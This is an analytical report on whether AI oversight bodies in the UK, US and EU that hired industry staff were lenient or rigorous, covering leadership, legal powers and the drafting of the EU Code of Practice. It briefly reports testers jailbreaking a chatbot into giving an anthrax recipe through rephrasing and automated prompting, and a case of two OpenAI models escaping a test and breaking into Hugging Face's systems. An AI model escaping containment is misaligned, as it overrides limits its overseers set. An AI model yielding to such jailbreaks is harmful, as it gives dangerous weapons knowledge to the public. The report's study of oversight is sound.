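# Was AI oversight staffed from industry lenient or rigorous? The evidence from the US, UK and EU, 2023 to 2026

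## The three oversight bodies and how leniency can be measured

Since 2023, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union have each set up a public body to examine the most capable AI models. The UK has the AI Security Institute ("the UK institute"). The US has a small center in the Commerce Department that has been renamed twice ("the US center"). The EU has the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. All three deal mainly with frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI.

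Many of the people who know how to test such a model learned to do it at one of those companies, so governments have hired from the industry they intend to oversee. Some of the officials who lead or staff these bodies used to work for an AI developer or had money in one. Critics call this a conflict of interest, and the usual reply is that hardly anyone else can do the job. The record since 2023 offers some evidence on whether the bodies with more industry people were more lenient or more rigorous with developers, but its interpretation depends on what each body is, what the law lets it do, and what "lenient" means.

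### Origins and size

The UK institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times report. The government announced a Frontier AI Taskforce in April 2023, put an initial £100 million into it, and in November turned it into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), justified the institute on the grounds that most tests of the most advanced systems took place inside the companies that made them, and nobody outside could verify the results.

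In February 2025 the UK government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Kyle (2025), then technology secretary, wrote to the chair of a Commons committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks and fraud. The institute says it has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year in funding.

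The Biden administration founded the American counterpart, the US AI Safety Institute, inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. Under its first director, it reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release, Insurance Journal reported when she left in February 2025. That June, the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Carvao (2025), writing the next day, saw a continued commitment to standards but a shift in emphasis from safety to "secure innovation". By autumn 2026 it had another new name, based on "super intelligence", the president's preferred term for AI.

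NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page sets out the center's current mandate. The center is to be industry's main point of contact in government, make voluntary agreements with developers and lead unclassified evaluations. It is also to "guard against burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This is a strange duty for an overseer, and if the center is lenient towards American companies, the mandate might be the reason, regardless of who works there.

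ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story, puts the center's budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of the UK institute's. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts it at about $15 million, with the UK institute's almost six times as large. Transformer's figure is higher because it includes a $10 million loan spread over two years, which the Associated Press evidently leaves out. Transformer also gives the UK institute more than three times the center's staff, so the US center probably has a few dozen people.

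The European Commission created the AI Office in early 2024 to carry out the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The Act imposes duties on companies that offer general-purpose models in the EU. The office's testing arm is small too. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the evaluation unit. The whole office is larger and does much besides testing.

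### Testing, agreements and codes

In pre-deployment testing, a developer gives an outside body access to a model for a limited time before releasing it, and the testers try to make it do things it should not. The methods are much the same before and after launch. The New York Times watched four testers at the UK institute work on a chatbot that had refused to list the ingredients for anthrax. They rephrased the request, then used an algorithm to send thousands of prompts, until the chatbot gave them a list of materials and a step-by-step recipe. Testers also measure what a model can do when it does not refuse, such as whether it can complete a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a skilled person 20 hours.

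The developer gets the results, without a pass or fail grade, and may fix any faults. Ministers said in the founding paper that the UK institute would not designate any system as "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions.

A government body's access to a developer's models usually depends on a voluntary agreement, which the developer can refuse, and some did. Rowe reported in *MPs on AI* that a Commons committee found in 2024 that the UK institute had been unable to access some developers' models for the tests it was meant to focus on. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that withheld access, a demand Wired-Gov published in the committee's own words. Without new legislation, publicity was about the only pressure available.

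Relying on voluntary access makes the effect of staffing harder to study. A tester that embarrasses a developer may lose access to its later models, so any body that depends on voluntary access has a reason to be lenient, even if none of its staff has ever worked in the industry.

The EU's July 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose models is a written standard that companies choose to sign. The duties behind it are law, so a developer who does not sign must still meet them and show how.

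### Who can demand, block or fine

As of December 2026 the bodies' own powers compare like this:

| | UK institute | US center | AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand access to a model | No, it can only ask | No, it can only ask | Yes |
| Block or withdraw a model | No | No, though the Commerce Department has used export controls to similar effect | Yes |
| Fine a developer | No | No | Yes, up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

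*Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists ten gaps in the country's AI framework, including the lack of statutory powers to access models and of any power to restrict or halt deployment. The MPs wrote that voluntary cooperation guarantees neither access before release nor action when the public assessment of a model differs from the company's own.

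Nobody in the US federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to the US center, as Transformer observed. On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that expressly disclaims any authority to create licensing, preclearance or permit requirements for models, as the law firm Alston & Bird stressed. The order instead offers a voluntary framework under which the government might get access to a model for up to 30 days before release, according to *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), by the law firm Skadden.

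Ten days later the same administration in effect took two models off the market. A Commerce Department letter of 12 June required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) called the step unprecedented. Anthropic shut off both models for everyone that night (Kahn, *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, 2026). Access came back at the start of July, when the department lifted controls "it never explained", according to the headline of Zafar's *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (2026).

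The legal basis was most likely the Export Controls Reform Act of 2018, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026). That act lets the department tell a company privately that it needs an export licence. So the US government can block a model, but the office that tests models does not hold that power. Transformer reported that the center seems to have tested the model days before the shutdown and that its evaluations had little influence on the decision. The episode therefore should not be credited to the center's strictness or to its staff.

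In Europe the developers' duties began to apply in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, lists the new powers under the AI Act. The AI Office can demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93), and impose fines (Article 101). It can also tell a provider to take a model down. The public, companies that build on a model, and whistleblowers each have a channel for complaints.

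It is not yet clear how forcefully the AI Office will use its powers. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. A month earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models escaped a test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the incident from a company blog post.

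### Capture and capacity

Regulatory capture occurs when an oversight body favours the interests of the firms it oversees over those of the public. A House of Lords committee warned in 2024 of a "real and growing" risk of it in AI, according to the technology lawyers' society SCL. On the capture view, officials from industry go easy on it because they share its assumptions, even without a bribe or the promise of a job. An official who spent years at a developer may assume, for example, that the launch date is fixed, or that a way around the safeguards is minor because every other model has the same flaw. Anthropic made roughly the second argument about the flaws behind the June 2026 order. The argument may have been correct, which is part of why capture is hard to diagnose.

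State capacity is a government's ability to understand and act on a technology with its own skills, staff and money. People who put capacity first argue that former insiders find faults that outsiders would miss. There is decent reason to believe this of the UK institute in particular, because its researchers are not told how developers train their top models, according to the New York Times. Someone who has trained such a model elsewhere can guess at things the testers have no right to ask. Such people are expensive to hire, but the institute pays at most £145,000 a year below the senior leadership, and many of its staff turned down multimillion-dollar packages to work there.

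Both the capture view and the capacity view can explain why a body staffed largely from industry publishes little, so that pattern doesn't show which view is right. The two views have different implications for how such a body treats different companies. If officials are captured, they should be more lenient with their former employers and with domestic industry than with rivals and foreign companies. The capacity view gives no reason to expect this and even suggests the opposite, because former employees know best where their old firm's safeguards are thin and should find more problems there.

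The capacity view predicts that bodies with experienced insiders should find serious problems that other competent testers missed, and should find fewer once those insiders leave. The idea of capture doesn't imply this. It predicts that oversight bodies will demand less of developers when people from industry arrive, even if the testing stays just as good.

The two views can also both be true, because they concern different stages of the work. Capacity affects whether officials find a fault, and capture mostly affects what they do next. A body could have excellent inspectors and still be very reluctant to act on what they find.

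### Three measures of strictness

Stringency is how much a rule requires of developers, how precisely, and with what penalty for failure. It is the easiest measure to check because one can assess it by reading the legal text. It works for the EU but is almost useless for the UK institute and the US center. Neither writes binding rules, so both would score near zero even if every employee were hostile to the industry.

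For those two bodies, a better measure is the number of named adverse findings, which are published statements in which an oversight body identifies a developer or its model and reports a fault in it. That number depends partly on who controls publication. In June 2026 a Republican senator wrote to the White House about reports that the administration had told the US center to stop publishing its test findings (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). NIST nevertheless lists later work on models from the Chinese company Z.ai. A drop in published findings about American models after that date would therefore be weak evidence of the testers' leniency.

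The definition also leaves out some findings. The New York Times agreed, for safety reasons, not to name the chatbot that provided the anthrax recipe, so that finding is adverse and public but unnamed. Developers publish some of the UK institute's findings in their own documents. Transformer pointed to OpenAI's and Anthropic's reports on their 2026 models, which list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none from the US center. Those reports identify the models, but the developers chose how to describe the findings.

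Leniency can also be measured by consequences, such as a fix, a delay or a fine. These matter most to the public but are the hardest to observe. A fine makes news, but a delay may look like an ordinary slip in the schedule, and a fix may leave no public trace.

The measures can give very different results for the same case, as an invented example shows. Suppose a government tester gets a new model three weeks before launch, under a voluntary agreement with the company that built it, where she used to work. On the fourth day she finds that a certain kind of prompt makes the model write working code to shut down a hospital's network. She tells the company privately. Its engineers retrain the safeguard, she tries again and fails, and the model goes on sale on the planned date. Stringency is zero because no rule required any of this, and there are no named adverse findings because nobody published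 anything. Yet the one consequence, the repair of a dangerous flaw, is about as good as oversight can produce.

People worried about capture would say that she spared her old employer a scandal and never asked for a delay, while those more concerned about capacity would say that an outsider might not have found the flaw in three weeks. To choose between these views, we would need to know what she would have done if the company had refused to fix the flaw, and whether she would have kept equally quiet about a competitor.

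## Who led and staffed the bodies

The tester in that example used to work for the company whose model she broke. Several leaders of the UK institute also used to work for AI companies, and for a few days in 2026 the US center's director was someone who had just left Anthropic. Most of the other leaders came from government or universities. The table lists the main people and any shareholdings in AI companies that news reports mention.

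| Person | Role | Before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ian Hogarth | Chair, UK institute | Technology investor and early backer of Anthropic; sold his stake after joining |
| Jade Leung | Chief technology officer, UK institute, to September 2026; also the prime minister's AI adviser from August 2025 | Led OpenAI's governance team; now the institute's vice-chair, with a part-time fellowship at Stanford |
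| Geoffrey Irving | Research director, then chief scientist, UK institute, from April 2024 | Led teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind; has announced he will leave to start a research nonprofit |
| Chris Summerfield | Research director, UK institute | University of Oxford |
| Oliver Ilott | Founding director, UK institute, to 2025 | Civil servant; now leads the government's AI Taskforce |
| Adam Beaumont | Interim director, UK institute, 2025 to August 2026 | Chief AI officer at GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency; went back there |
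| Henry de Zoete | Director, UK institute, since August 2026 | Start-up founder and government adviser |
| Paul Christiano | Head of AI safety, US center, from April 2024 | OpenAI; founded the nonprofit Alignment Research Center |
| Collin Burns | Director, US center, for four days in April 2026 | OpenAI, then Anthropic; reportedly gave up Anthropic stock |
| Chris Fall | Director, US center, April to July 2026 | Energy Department, then the research nonprofit MITRE |
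| Arvind Raman | Acting director, US center, since July 2026 | Dean of engineering at Purdue University; also heads NIST |

### Lab scientists, career officials

Officials ran the UK institute, while people from the labs took senior technical jobs. Beaumont had worked in government since 2007, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*, and his predecessor, Ilott, left for a bigger job in the institute's parent ministry. Ilott then moved in August 2026 to lead an AI Taskforce in the prime minister's new office, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026).

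De Zoete is harder to classify. UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026) describes him as a long-standing government adviser who helped set up the institute and founded Look After My Bills, a start-up that went through the Silicon Valley programme Y Combinator. He is therefore a technology entrepreneur, but his company dealt with household bills rather than AI development. His chief strategy officer, Nate Burnikell, joined the civil service through an internship scheme and has spent his career there.

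Summerfield's background is also a bit unclear, because the AI Security Institute describes him and Irving together as having "collectively led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford". Irving led teams at both companies, and an early progress report mentions recruiting leaders "from DeepMind and Oxford", so Oxford is the safe affiliation to give for Summerfield.

Hogarth had invested in an AI developer but had not worked for one. According to The Star, he told an interviewer that he sold his Anthropic shares to avoid a conflict of interest and that the choice was "expensive". Anthropic was worth about $4 billion at the start of 2023 and, at the time of the interview, might soon have been worth $900 billion. At that valuation, a stake kept since early 2023 would have grown about 200-fold, before dilution from later funding rounds. Hogarth could not have known this when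 he sold, but he still gave up shares in a company he evidently believed in, and he no longer gains when Anthropic does well.

In Washington, Elizabeth Kelly led the center until February 2025. Its most prominent recruit from a lab was Christiano, whom the Commerce Department named head of AI safety in April 2024. GovExec's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024) lists him with a research director from the University of Southern California and others. A year after Kelly left the center, the department chose Burns to lead it. He had been on Anthropic's technical staff since December 2024, according to MeriTalk, and the White House forced him out because of his connection to the company. His successor, Fall, had spent nearly four years at MITRE and before that ran the Energy Department's Office of Science. When Fall resigned in July, Raman took over while remaining director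 of NIST, and in November ABC News reported that the center still had no permanent head.

Leung worked on governance, and Irving and Christiano are known for safety research. None of them came from the commercial side of the labs. People in governance and safety jobs often argue for more caution inside a company, and those who leave for a government salary may well be the most worried. If the UK institute turns out to be tough on developers, this selection could explain it as well as technical skill could. The same institute staffed with former sales managers might then behave quite differently.

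### Irving's account of the move

Irving is the only one of these people to have written at length about moving from industry to government. He gives two reasons in *Why I joined AISI*, a recruitment essay for the institute. He thought that safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that he could achieve more in government, where few senior researchers worked on policy. He believes that most people at the labs mean well but that the market constantly pushes them to put speed before caution.

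He also had a more personal reason. Safety work inside a lab makes models safer, but it also speeds up AI progress. Irving thought the arguments for doing it anyway were often correct, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". This suggests he didn't go into government to protect his old employer, though he was writing a hiring pitch and had reason to make the move look principled.

His later essay, *Reflections on AISI*, written when he was about to leave in 2026, is more useful because he admits a mistake. When he left DeepMind, he assumed he was giving up safety research, because he thought the important work needed the access and scale of a big developer. He now calls this "a bad take" and blames his "AI lab blinders". He writes that safety teams at the companies stick to a fairly narrow range of strategies, partly because of culture and "a dose of groupthink".

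This is close to what people worried about capture describe, although by his account the assumption gradually faded. His belief about research is also a fairly harmless example, and a similar blind spot about launch dates would matter more.

According to the same essay, within days of Irving's arrival, colleagues asked him to help word the Seoul commitments, a set of voluntary safety promises that leading developers made in May 2024. He had left DeepMind only a few months earlier. Irving says the purpose was to get the technical details right. Officials had good reason to want someone like him for that, but a critic could reasonably object to a recent DeepMind manager editing promises meant for DeepMind and its competitors.

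### The White House

The White House, not the US center's leaders, sets American AI policy, and the people there with industry backgrounds came from product management and investment. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) calls David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, two Silicon Valley figures, key architects of the Trump administration's AI agenda. Krishnan led product teams at Microsoft, Facebook and Twitter, then joined the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz in 2021 and invested in AI and crypto there, according to the Milken Institute's *Sriram Krishnan*.

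Neither man now runs AI policy day to day. Sacks left his White House post early in 2026, and Krishnan was due to leave at the end of June. The Next Web's *Trump’s top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down* credits him with helping to broker early access deals with Google, Microsoft and xAI. If these deals resemble the center's other voluntary agreements, Krishnan, a former venture capitalist, helped government testers get access to models sooner, which complicates the view that officials who were investors weaken oversight.

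Sacks and Krishnan may both keep some influence. Krishnan planned to start an institution outside government to work on AI policy, and Axios reported that Ryan Baasch, an aide at the National Economic Council, was continuing the two men's agenda inside the administration. Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, along with Michael Kratsios, the head of the White House science office. In the autumn Trump asked the science council for a report on AI's risks, so Sacks has a role in advising on the risks of an industry he comes from.

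By June the most visible officials were Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, who signed the letter that took Anthropic's models offline. In October Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, who had earlier chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and served as a federal prosecutor. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance and Bessent also sit on it.

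The careers of White House officials matter for the center because it now has closer ties to the White House. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the center's leaders had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, ABC News reported in November. If that is right, the center's findings may pass through White House officials, whose backgrounds a count of the center's own staff would miss.

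### Brussels

The EU's staffing is hard to compare with that of the US and UK because the EU split the work. The AI Office enforces the law, but it did not write the Code of Practice. *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025) explains that the Office organised an eleven-month process in which 13 scientists led the drafting. More than 1,000 participants from companies, universities, civil society and governments commented on the text over four rounds, in workshops and in writing.

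Industry could therefore take part officially without anyone changing jobs, and a developer that disliked a clause could object under its own name. Soder and Prović see the independent chairs as a possible improvement on traditional standards bodies, where fees can keep smaller groups out, but they warn that consulting so many people can end up being for show.

"Independent" describes the chairs' role in the drafting. A chair could still have worked at a lab, hold shares in one or take research money from one, and the same is true of the officials who run the AI Office. Ranking the EU fairly would require checking each person's ties to industry. It would also require deciding whether the chairs count as staff, since they wrote the text but have no part in fining anyone who breaks the law behind it.

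### Below the top

A body's leaders can give a misleading picture of the rest of its staff. A photo caption in the New York Times report describes the UK institute as "staffed by alumni from OpenAI and Google", but the article says its roughly 100 employees came from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. The institute says its technical staff have experience in "leading industry, academic and nonprofit labs". These descriptions don't show whether former lab employees make up a tenth of the staff or half.

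Any such figure would also depend on who counts as coming from industry. Someone who trained models at DeepMind clearly does. An engineer who spent two years on Google Maps may know nothing about frontier models, but she has worked for a company that builds them and may still own its shares. A doctoral student who interned at Anthropic for a summer has a weaker financial tie and possibly more relevant knowledge.

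Because the US center is much smaller than the UK institute, five recruits from a lab could raise the share of its staff who came from labs by more than ten percentage points, compared with about five points at the institute. The center has also lost people, according to ABC News, so a figure from one year may be quite wrong the next.

Some people work in a ministry without being its employees. openDemocracy's *Top civil servant boomeranged between government and Tony Blair Institute* found that the Tony Blair Institute, the Ellison Institute of Technology and the AI company Faculty had placed staff in the ministry that housed the UK institute. In one case, the Tony Blair Institute hired the civil servant who led the government's AI programme, then lent them back to the ministry to do the same job. A count of permanent staff would list that civil servant as having left, even though they still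 worked there. The report concerns the ministry's policy work and contains no claim that any of these people tested models.

### Shares, recusal and the next job

Governments can make an official with industry ties sell shares, keep them out of certain decisions, or limit which jobs they take afterwards. Hogarth sold shares, and Burns seems to have done something similar. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, said that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job, according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarises a Washington Post report. Burns lost the post anyway, and the next researcher who considers giving up shares for a government job will probably have heard about it.

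Selling shares in a former employer removes one motive for leniency, but an official may still have friends there or hope to return. Some of the UK institute's staff call their time there a "tour of duty", a term for a temporary posting. An official who expects to apply to Anthropic in two years might avoid annoying the company, but might also try to impress it by finding a flaw that its own engineers missed.

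The best-documented British conflict of interest involves Matt Clifford, who was not on the UK institute's staff. He advised the prime minister on AI and chaired ARIA, a public agency that funds high-risk research, much of it on AI. In September 2026 he joined Anthropic as managing director of international affairs, and at first he intended to keep the ARIA chair.

The science minister, McDonald (2026), later told a Commons committee that officials had learned of Clifford's plan on 31 July and assessed it under the code of conduct for board members of public bodies. In August they agreed that he could stay if he kept out of decisions that might benefit Anthropic and did not pass on what he learned at ARIA. The public heard of the job on 2 September. Two days later the committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called the arrangement "a clear conflict of interest" in the House of Commons' *AI safety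 and ARIA governance* (2026), and asked whether any conflict would be too serious for recusal. Clifford resigned on 6 September. McDonald's reply gives no example of a conflict that would be too serious.

The minister let him stay until 6 November to hand over, under stricter terms. ARIA could not agree any partnership with Anthropic during that time, Clifford could not use the post to help Anthropic raise money or its profile, and the agency had to report to the ministry every two weeks. These serious restrictions came after the row, whereas in August officials had been content with recusal. The rules managed the conflict of interest, but it seems to have ended because of the publicity. Clifford has said that nobody asked him to resign.

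Tom Darling, who runs a campaign group critical of the technology companies, argued against such moves in openDemocracy's *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s Sovereign AI*. He noted that the government had abolished the committee that vetted former officials' new jobs. A new system has replaced it, but he wants a waiting period written into law. Anthropic had already hired Rishi Sunak, the former prime minister. Ball, who had defended Burns, went to OpenAI.

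By contrast, none of the four people who have left or are leaving top jobs at the UK institute has so far gone back to a developer. Ilott stayed in government and Beaumont returned to GCHQ. Leung gave up her full-time posts for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), and became the institute's vice-chair. Irving is leaving for his own nonprofit. Their choices count somewhat against the idea that they were lenient in order to get hired, but four people is a very small sample and junior staff may have chosen differently.

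### Which body had the most industry people?

From 20 to 23 April 2026, the US center's director was a man who had just left Anthropic, while the UK institute's director came from an intelligence agency. Judged by the directors' last jobs, the US center would have seemed closer to industry that week. A week later, neither body had a director from an AI company.

Across the whole senior team, the UK institute had more people who had worked at a frontier developer than the US center did. Leung and Irving worked there together for more than two years, in jobs with real influence over the testing. The US center had Christiano in a comparable position, and later Burns for less than a week. The gap narrowed in the autumn of 2026, when Leung stepped back and Irving was leaving.

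Shareholdings give no clear order. Each body had one leader with a reported stake in Anthropic, and both men gave it up.

If "industry" includes technology firms and investors in general, the British count gains de Zoete. The US count gains nobody at the center, but it gains Krishnan and Sacks if it includes the officials who decide what the center may do. On that wider count, the US arrangement in 2025 would have looked at least as close to industry as the British one, and closer to the industry's investors.

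Whether senior technical staff had worked at a developer is probably the best of these measures for judging the effect of staffing, because senior technical staff influence what gets tested and how seriously colleagues take a result. By that measure, the UK institute had more industry background than the US center for most of the period.

Between them, the people in the table have worked for or invested in OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, but none has a reported tie to Meta or xAI. If the capture view is right, we would expect the bodies to treat Meta and xAI more harshly than the other three.

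## How strict the EU's rules for general-purpose models turned out

The EU's AI Act sets broad duties for developers of general-purpose models, and the Code of Practice supplies the detail. Under the Act, every developer needs a copyright policy, for example, and developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Code went through three published drafts before the final version of 10 July 2025, so anyone can compare the versions.

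The Act fixes the fines, so that part of the rules' strictness never changed. The Code's drafters could change only how much a company has to do and how exactly the text describes it.

### Thirteen experts, a thousand participants

The AI Office opened the drafting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *First draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The 13 experts, mostly academics, and about 1,000 participants worked in four groups. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to identify "systemic risk" (the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models), how to reduce it by technical means and how companies should govern it.

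The experts presented the European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) on 14 November, after about six weeks of work that drew on nearly 430 submissions. The draft outlined 22 measures, and the experts admitted that it was "light in detail". They planned to add narrower sub-measures under each measure, with key performance indicators to show whether a company had complied. The indicators were to be specific, hard to circumvent and more demanding for the gravest risks.

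Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) records that the second draft, of 19 December, added new obligations. The third draft, of 11 March 2025, dropped the performance indicators. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) calls the new structure "more streamlined". LexisNexis (2025) describes a move from prescriptive rules to expected results, with more room for companies to choose how to reach them.

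The Code became looser on this point than the experts had planned. There is a reasonable case for the change, because an indicator written in early 2025 might be useless for the models of 2026, and companies tend to focus on whatever the regulator measures. But it is harder to prove that a company breached a general duty than that it missed a numerical target.

### What became of the main provisions

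The list of risks that companies must assess changed the most. The first draft had six, including cyber-attacks, chemical and biological weapons, loss of control over a model, and large-scale discrimination. The second draft separated systemic risks, which companies had to assess and reduce, from "additional risks" that they could consider. The third draft moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the compulsory list to the optional one. A company would need to look at this risk only if the risk was reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's most powerful capabilities.

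Signatories to the final text must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also list other possible risks, including risks to fundamental rights, and decide which are systemic for their model. Discrimination was therefore partly restored, since a company must consider it but decides for itself whether the risk is serious enough to count. The result is looser than the first draft and somewhat stricter than the third.

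The copyright rules also became looser, at least for data that companies get from others. The early drafts required "copyright due diligence" on such datasets. The third draft required only reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information, and the final text has no such duty. The rules on a model's output loosened and then partly tightened again. A ban on infringing uses became a duty to make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output, and the final version requires "appropriate and proportionate" technical safeguards, plus terms of use that forbid infringement. Signatories must also keep their web crawlers away from known piracy sites and respect the files in which website owners refuse crawling.

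The final Code kept the requirement for outside evaluation, with two exceptions. The European think tank interface (2025), which wanted compulsory outside assessment before release, wrote that the issue was still "fiercely contested" in March 2025. The third draft called for companies to have independent experts evaluate models with systemic risk, according to the British trade association techUK (2025). Under the final Code, a company can skip the outside evaluation if its model is at least as safe as one that has already gone through the process, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators and found none. A public call open for 20 working days counts as a sufficient search.

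That second exception could matter a lot, because few organisations can test a frontier model well and the developer chooses among them. Still, a company that signed the Code has to explain why nobody outside tested its model, whereas in Britain it can refuse outside testing without giving a reason.

The rules on incident reporting became much more precise. The Act says only that companies must report serious incidents "without undue delay". The first draft of the Code devoted one of its 22 measures to the subject, and the final Code sets deadlines, counted from when the company learns that its model was involved. The company must make a first report within two days if critical infrastructure suffers serious disruption, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. The deadlines mostly make the duty clearer, but they also make it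 possible to catch a company that reports late.

Public transparency requirements, by contrast, became weaker. Hugging Face, which also builds models, complained in *EU AI Act* (2025) that the third draft weakened transparency requirements overall, to the disadvantage of smaller players. Under the final text, the AI Office sees signatories' full safety frameworks and model reports, but signatories publish only summaries, and only as far as this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

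On the whole, the provisions about catastrophic risk held or became firmer, while copyright, fundamental rights and openness to the public lost ground.

### The case that lobbying weakened it

In April 2025, between the third draft and the final text, the campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl published *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation into the drafting. It draws on interviews with insiders, several of them anonymous, and on confidential lobby papers that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU governments.

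Its strongest evidence is about access. Companies that build models had their own workshops with the chairs. The reported list of invitees included 15 US companies, nearly half the total. About 350 other organisations had no access to them, and sources said they never received the promised minutes. In the ordinary meetings, these organisations submitted questions beforehand through an app, where others could vote for the questions. They could not unmute themselves and could react to a speaker only with emojis. Civil society groups got one workshop of their own, after the third draft, where they were told that only minor changes were still possible.

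In January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Developers were outnumbered, but numbers matter less when a company meets the chairs in a small workshop.

The lobby papers come closer to showing influence on the text. Google and Microsoft both asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to be moved to the optional list, and it was moved there in the third draft. Both also objected to the copyright measures, which were then softened.

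This still doesn't prove that the companies caused the changes. The chairs may have had their own legal reason, since the Act ties systemic risk to a model's most advanced capabilities, and even a fairly weak model can discriminate on a large scale. None of the published evidence shows who made the decision or why. The investigation also came out before the final text, which partly restored the coverage of discrimination. Corporate Europe Observatory is a campaign group opposed to corporate influence, and it has a small stake in the copyright dispute because at least two of its books are in a pirated collection that Meta used for training.

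The companies did not win everything. External evaluation stayed in, even though one of the anonymous sources said that industry had pushed back against it too, but far less than on copyright. This could mean that lobbying worked best where companies cared most, or that the chairs cared most about catastrophic risk and gave way elsewhere.

The last months of drafting are the least clear. In June 2025, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, claimed in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that a few leading US companies had bilateral meetings with the Commission and exclusive access to the latest text. They gave no source, and they were arguing for a strong Code. If they are right, the other thousand participants could not respond to the version that mattered most.

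The US government also put pressure on the EU. In February 2025 the Trump administration threatened tariffs over foreign fines and taxes on American technology companies, and in April the US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code. The Commission also wanted to cut regulation. Virkkunen, its technology chief, promised that the Code would not add "any extra burden", a week after Meta and Google had criticised it. With so much pressure for lighter rules, it is very hard to say how much the companies' workshops contributed.

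### The Commission and the industry reply

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, denied that anyone had received "structural favouring" and said that all participants had the same opportunity to engage through the same channels (Kroet, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). His account is hard to reconcile with the workshops held only for model providers. It also covers only access, so it leaves open whether the text became weaker.

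The industry association CCIA, whose members include Google, Meta and Amazon, complained that the Code was too burdensome. Meta had called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. Such complaints are weak evidence of strictness, because a company that hopes for further concessions has good reason to keep complaining. Nemitz and Oueslati point to carmakers, who have long protested that new emission targets go too far and then met them.

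Members of the European Parliament worried instead about too little oversight. Eight current and former members wrote to Virkkunen of their "great concern" about how the third draft treated fundamental rights. Brando Benifei's later complaint about the Hugging Face break-in was also about too little oversight.

### Who signed

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the whole Code, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). xAI, which Soares lists as X, the name of its social network, signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

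Meta must still show by other means that it meets its duties under the Act, and xAI must do the same for transparency and copyright. Nemitz and Oueslati expected this to take considerable effort, since a company would have to demonstrate that its own methods work as well as the Code's.

Companies had leverage while the experts were still writing the Code because the drafters needed their signatures. A civil society representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that without the companies the Code would be "a joke", so the drafters wanted to give them enough to make them sign. Meta announced in February 2025, five months before the text was final, that it would not sign, and any concessions the drafters made after that did not change its decision. Google had also cast doubt on its participation, but it signed.

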